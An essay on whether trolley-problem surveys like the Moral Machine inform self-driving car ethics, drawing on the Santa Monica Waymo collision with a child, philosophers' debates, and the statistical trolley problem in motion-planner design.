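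The team also had unpublished data from nine sliders, which visitors could set after a session to show how much each factor should matter. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. The table compares the answers of the 585,531 people who used the sliders with the other results.

| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Most common slider answer | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
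| Number of lives | strongly favour more | favour more | save more |
| Age | strongly favour the young | favour the young | treat equally |
| Crossing legally | favour the lawful | favour the lawful | treat equally in the first study, save the lawful in the second |
| Status | favour high status | treat equally | treat equally |
| Fitness | weakly favour the fit | treat equally | treat equally |
| Gender | weakly favour women | treat equally | treat equally |

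The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people, when given the option, want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and that they strongly support saving more lives. The main disagreement is about age, and about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose treating ages equally.

The sliders are weaker evidence on age than the number of users suggests, because each one started at a position estimated roughly from the choices the visitor had just made. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider in question. But people who adjust a suggested value often stay close to it, and some visitors may have wanted to match their earlier choices. Both effects would bring the slider settings closer to the choices made in the game. The result for status is more convincing, because the most common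 answer was equality even though the starting points leaned towards high status.

Bigman and Gray asked people about a rule, so their question is the better guide to whether people would accept one that weighs age. But "treat equally" does not settle which way the car should go when it must hit either a child or a pensioner. That takes something else, such as a rule to stay in the lane. The Moral Machine shows which features influence people when they have to pick a victim, so it may be a better guide to how they would react to a particular crash, including one in which a car that ignores age has killed a child.

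### Comparing language models with people

Researchers also use the data to compare language models' judgement with people's. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave thousands of these dilemmas to 75 model configurations and measured how far each one's nine AMCEs were from the human ones. Larger models were closer, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. A closer match does not mean better judgement, because a model that matched the human scores perfectly would favour executives over homeless people, a preference that many visitors dropped when they set the sliders.

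## Do trolley cases misdescribe the ethics of real driving?

In the Moral Machine, the car has no working brakes, and the only decision left is whom it hits. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a robotaxi with working brakes hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. One crash cannot show what crashes are usually like, but two federal agencies have investigated this one, so it is possible to look for where someone's decision made a difference.

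### The Santa Monica collision

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the events from video. The Waymo car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned a corner and drove at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but struck her with the right side of its front end, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

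Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so on these figures the robotaxi's impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the human driver's. The NTSB has not published an impact speed.

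Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the "same situation", presumably already doing 17 mph. That leaves out the choice of speed, which may have mattered more than anything the car did after it saw her. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Here that amount was 17² − 6² = 253. A car doing 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose, so it would have stopped before it reached her. (This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when the girl was somewhere else.)

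Many human drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo car. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, unlike many people.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is asking about speed too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The notice also describes the SUV as double-parked, which the NTSB's later account does not support. NHTSA later asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

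Neither agency has published a cause. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November without reporting an outcome.

Nothing published so far suggests that the car had to choose between victims. It had no passenger to sacrifice, and braking was the best option for everyone. The harder decision was how fast to drive past a line of stopped cars outside a school, and Waymo had made that decision in its software before the girl opened her door.

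### Would a car ever have to choose?

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2018) criticizes trolley cases for needing two conditions that may not occur together: the crash must be unavoidable, and the car must still have enough control to determine whom it harms. He rejects the common complaint that trolley cases are too rare to matter, because even rare situations will occur over enough miles, and the software has to do something when they do.

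If part of the car has failed, other parts may well have failed too, in which case the car has no choice to make. If the car is working and somebody steps out in front of it beside a wall, its speed determines both whether it can choose and how much harm each option would do. At low speed the car has time to choose, but hitting the wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control left to choose.

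This is a good argument against dilemmas that set a passenger's life against a pedestrian's, as the 2016 surveys did. It is weaker when everyone at risk is on foot, because a car doing 30 mph can kill a pedestrian and still be easy to steer, so it might conceivably have to hit one person or another. Himmelreich says only that deadly speed and control of the car might conflict, because whether they do depends on engineering facts he could not settle.

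Keeling grants for the sake of argument that no car will ever meet a trolley case, and replies that such cases could still be relevant. His comparison is with the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. Trolley cases, on this view, are idealised in the same way. They strip a situation down until it is possible to see which properties of an act make it right or wrong.

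In an example of Keeling's, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into him, he will die but everybody else will be saved. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so something besides the amount of harm must count, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

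Keeling offers the example in reply to Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2019) that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that thinking about trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to improve self-driving cars. De Freitas and colleagues would rather test whether the cars drive competently in ordinary traffic. Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not make a car better at avoiding harm, but says that complaining about this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

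Waymo's record with school buses supports de Freitas on where the practical problems are, because its cars have failed in situations where the right action was clear. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is reviewing 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some kept passing such buses, mostly after the company said it had finished installing a software fix. In an earlier incident in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

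But a competence test needs a pass mark. Everyone agrees that a car should stop for a school bus, but reasonable people may disagree about whether 17 mph was slow enough in Santa Monica. A test with a 10 mph limit will protect more children and delay more people than one with a 20 mph limit, and somebody has to decide how much delay the extra protection is worth.

Keeling's gas comparison shows that a case can be informative without ever happening. It is less convincing as a reason to trust what people say about trolley cases. Physicists can measure a real gas to find out where the ideal gas law goes wrong, but nobody has a comparable instrument for moral judgements. Keeling calls it a "not unreasonable hope" that what matters in ideal cases also matters in messier ones. Himmelreich is more doubtful, because people's judgement may be poor in situations so unlike any they know.

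The comparison also supports the philosophers' method more than the surveys. It gives a reason to contrast trolley cases when looking for a principle, but it would take a further argument to show that the Moral Machine's percentages are a guide to what a car should do.

### Risk and responsibility

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) identify three important differences between programming a car and solving the trolley problem. First, many people decide in advance how the car will respond, while a bystander at a switch decides alone and on the spot. Second, real driving raises questions of moral and legal responsibility that trolley cases leave out. Third, a programmer has to deal with risk, while the bystander knows what will happen.

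Responsibility is part of the Santa Monica case. Police said the girl had crossed away from both the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). But Waymo chose to send cars past a school at drop-off time and chose how they drive there. A drawing of a car and a pedestrian leaves out all of this except whether the pedestrian is crossing legally.

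Keeling replies that trolley cases don't have to supply the whole answer. If letting someone die is morally different from killing them, it remains so even if responsibility also matters. This seems right, but a car's software must also give each consideration a weight, and the right weight may depend on the other considerations. Studying them one at a time would miss this. For example, sacrificing a passenger to save a pedestrian might be easier to justify if the passenger had ordered the car to speed.

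The argument about risk goes deeper. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car considers several ways the world might be, ω₁ to ωₙ. In one of them a child steps into the road, and in another she does not. For each available action a, the car works out

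EU(a) = Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(a, ωᵢ)

and takes the action with the highest total. Here cr(ωᵢ) is how confident the car is that the world is ωᵢ, and u(a, ωᵢ) is the moral value of what would happen if it did a in that world. It is Goodall's formula again, with value in place of severity.

Uncertainty affects only the credences, cr. Someone still has to assign the utilities, u, because an expected value can't be calculated without first deciding how valuable each outcome is. Keeling thinks trolley cases can help by showing which properties of an outcome matter, including whether the car killed someone or let them die.

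He is right that risk does not remove the question of value. But trolley cases can fill in only part of u, because they compare deaths with other deaths. A car approaching a line of stopped vehicles has to weigh a small chance of injury against a few seconds' delay, and choices between victims can't show how to make that tradeoff.

Some moral principles also do not fit easily into the formula. Every car journey carries some chance of killing somebody, so a strict rule against killing one person to save others would ban driving if it covered every such chance. A more sensible version needs a threshold of acceptable risk, which trolley cases cannot supply because every death in them is certain. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles to come out of the trolley literature can handle "garden-variety risk". Keeling could reply that expected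 value handles it well, but that means adopting a contested moral theory that trolley cases are often used to argue against.

### Learned software and public decisions

Trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, an approach engineers call top-down design. Much of the software in self-driving cars is instead bottom-up. It learns from examples, and no line of code specifies whom to protect. Himmelreich worries that ethicists could end up writing rules for a kind of machine that engineers are not building.

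Keeling accepts that this objection is decisive against one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have used them to design procedures for a car to follow in a crash. Derek Leben's, for instance, estimates everyone's chance of survival under each option and picks the option that is best for whoever has the lowest chance. A car that learns from examples does not work this way, and it may not even have a count of the people involved.

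Keeling responds by separating a procedure for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A utilitarian may think that acts are right when they do the most good and still advise people to be grateful and kind without calculating the consequences. Similarly, a moral principle could guide the engineers who design and test the software, even if the software never applies it. His example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. It permits turning a trolley away from five people towards one, because turning it saves the five and the one person's death plays no part in saving them. It forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because his death would be the means of saving the five.

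This reply saves moral principles from the objection, but they remain hard to test for. Engineers can check fairly easily whether a trained car passes cyclists at a safe distance, while it is much less clear how they would check whether it respects Kamm's distinction. Copying human drivers does not avoid the problem, because people's driving already reflects values. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied with the pedestrian's age and race.

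He also thinks trolley cases focus on the wrong kind of question, which is what one person should do. The real task is to find shared rules that people who disagree about morality can live under. That is a political problem, and he thinks it calls for compromise.

Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the rules, but denies that acceptance is enough. If most people wanted cars to follow an immoral principle, that principle would still be a bad choice. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and people accept them. So moral argument has a place in the political debate, but it cannot determine who should make the final decision or how to treat the people who lose.

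John Harris (2020) criticises the Moral Machine more harshly. According to Nyholm, Harris argues that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through people's gut reactions to cartoons. He also objects to the idea of a car that "targets" some people rather than others, since this would let a machine judge who deserves to live.

The first complaint would defeat a proposal to program cars directly from the survey results, but Bonnefon's team didn't propose that. A legislature may reasonably want to know what the public thinks before it deliberates. The second complaint is a strong objection to some of what the Moral Machine measured, such as the low priority that visitors gave to criminals. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants also rejected that kind of discrimination when they had the option. However, a rule to stay in the lane also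 determines who gets hurt.

### The statistical trolley problem

Bonnefon and his Moral Machine colleagues answer the complaint that real cars will never face such dilemmas with what they call the statistical trolley problem. They argue that small driving choices, repeated over millions of trips, determine which groups suffer more deaths, even if no single trip involves a dilemma.

Suppose a self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a truck comes up on its left. The closer the car keeps to the truck, the safer the cyclist is and the more danger the car's passenger is in. The table gives invented numbers of deaths per billion such encounters.

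| Distance from the cyclist | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 metres | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 metres | 1 | 6 | 7 |

A car that minimises deaths keeps 2 metres away from cyclists, while one that puts its passengers first keeps 1 metre away. Leben's procedure would give 1.5 metres, because at that distance the person in the most danger faces a risk of only 4 in a billion. Eight more cyclists and five fewer passengers die under the 1-metre rule than under the 2-metre rule, though on almost every trip nobody notices a difference.

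Software can make this choice without containing anything that looks like a moral rule. The part of a self-driving car that plans its path, the motion planner, can compare many possible paths and take the one with the lowest cost. In a simple version, the cost of a path is

cost = w₁ · (risk to the cyclist) + w₂ · (risk to the passenger).

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each person's safety counts. If both are 1, the costs are the totals in the table and the car keeps 2 metres from the cyclist. If an engineer doubles w₂ to make passengers feel safer, the costs become 11, 12 and 13, and the car moves to 1 metre from the cyclist.

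Himmelreich makes a similar point. How one person approaches a crosswalk makes little difference overall, but a company's software handles every crosswalk its cars use in the same way. He and Bonnefon's team hardly disagree about the facts of driving, but they draw different lessons from them. Himmelreich sees a reason to study ordinary driving instead of trolley cases, while Bonnefon and his colleagues see a reason to think that the trolley problem's question about who bears the harm was a real one all along.

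The statistical version avoids several of the objections because it does not require an unavoidable crash or a car that knows who will die, and it applies to learned software as much as to explicit rules. It gives less support to the surveys, whose participants chose between certain deaths rather than dividing up risks of a few in a billion.

The example still resembles a trolley case, because it offers only three options, all of them ways of overtaking. The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the truck has gone. If waiting reduced deaths over a billion trips from 7 to 1 and added ten seconds to each trip, the delays would total about 317 years, or roughly 53 years for each life saved. Whether that is too much is a question about safety and convenience, and it is closer to what NHTSA is asking about Santa Monica than anything in the Moral Machine.

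Choices like these can also favour some people over others without anybody intending it. Himmelreich notes that in American law the damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's family has lost. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its payouts would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The cars would then protect executives better than homeless people without having to tell them apart.
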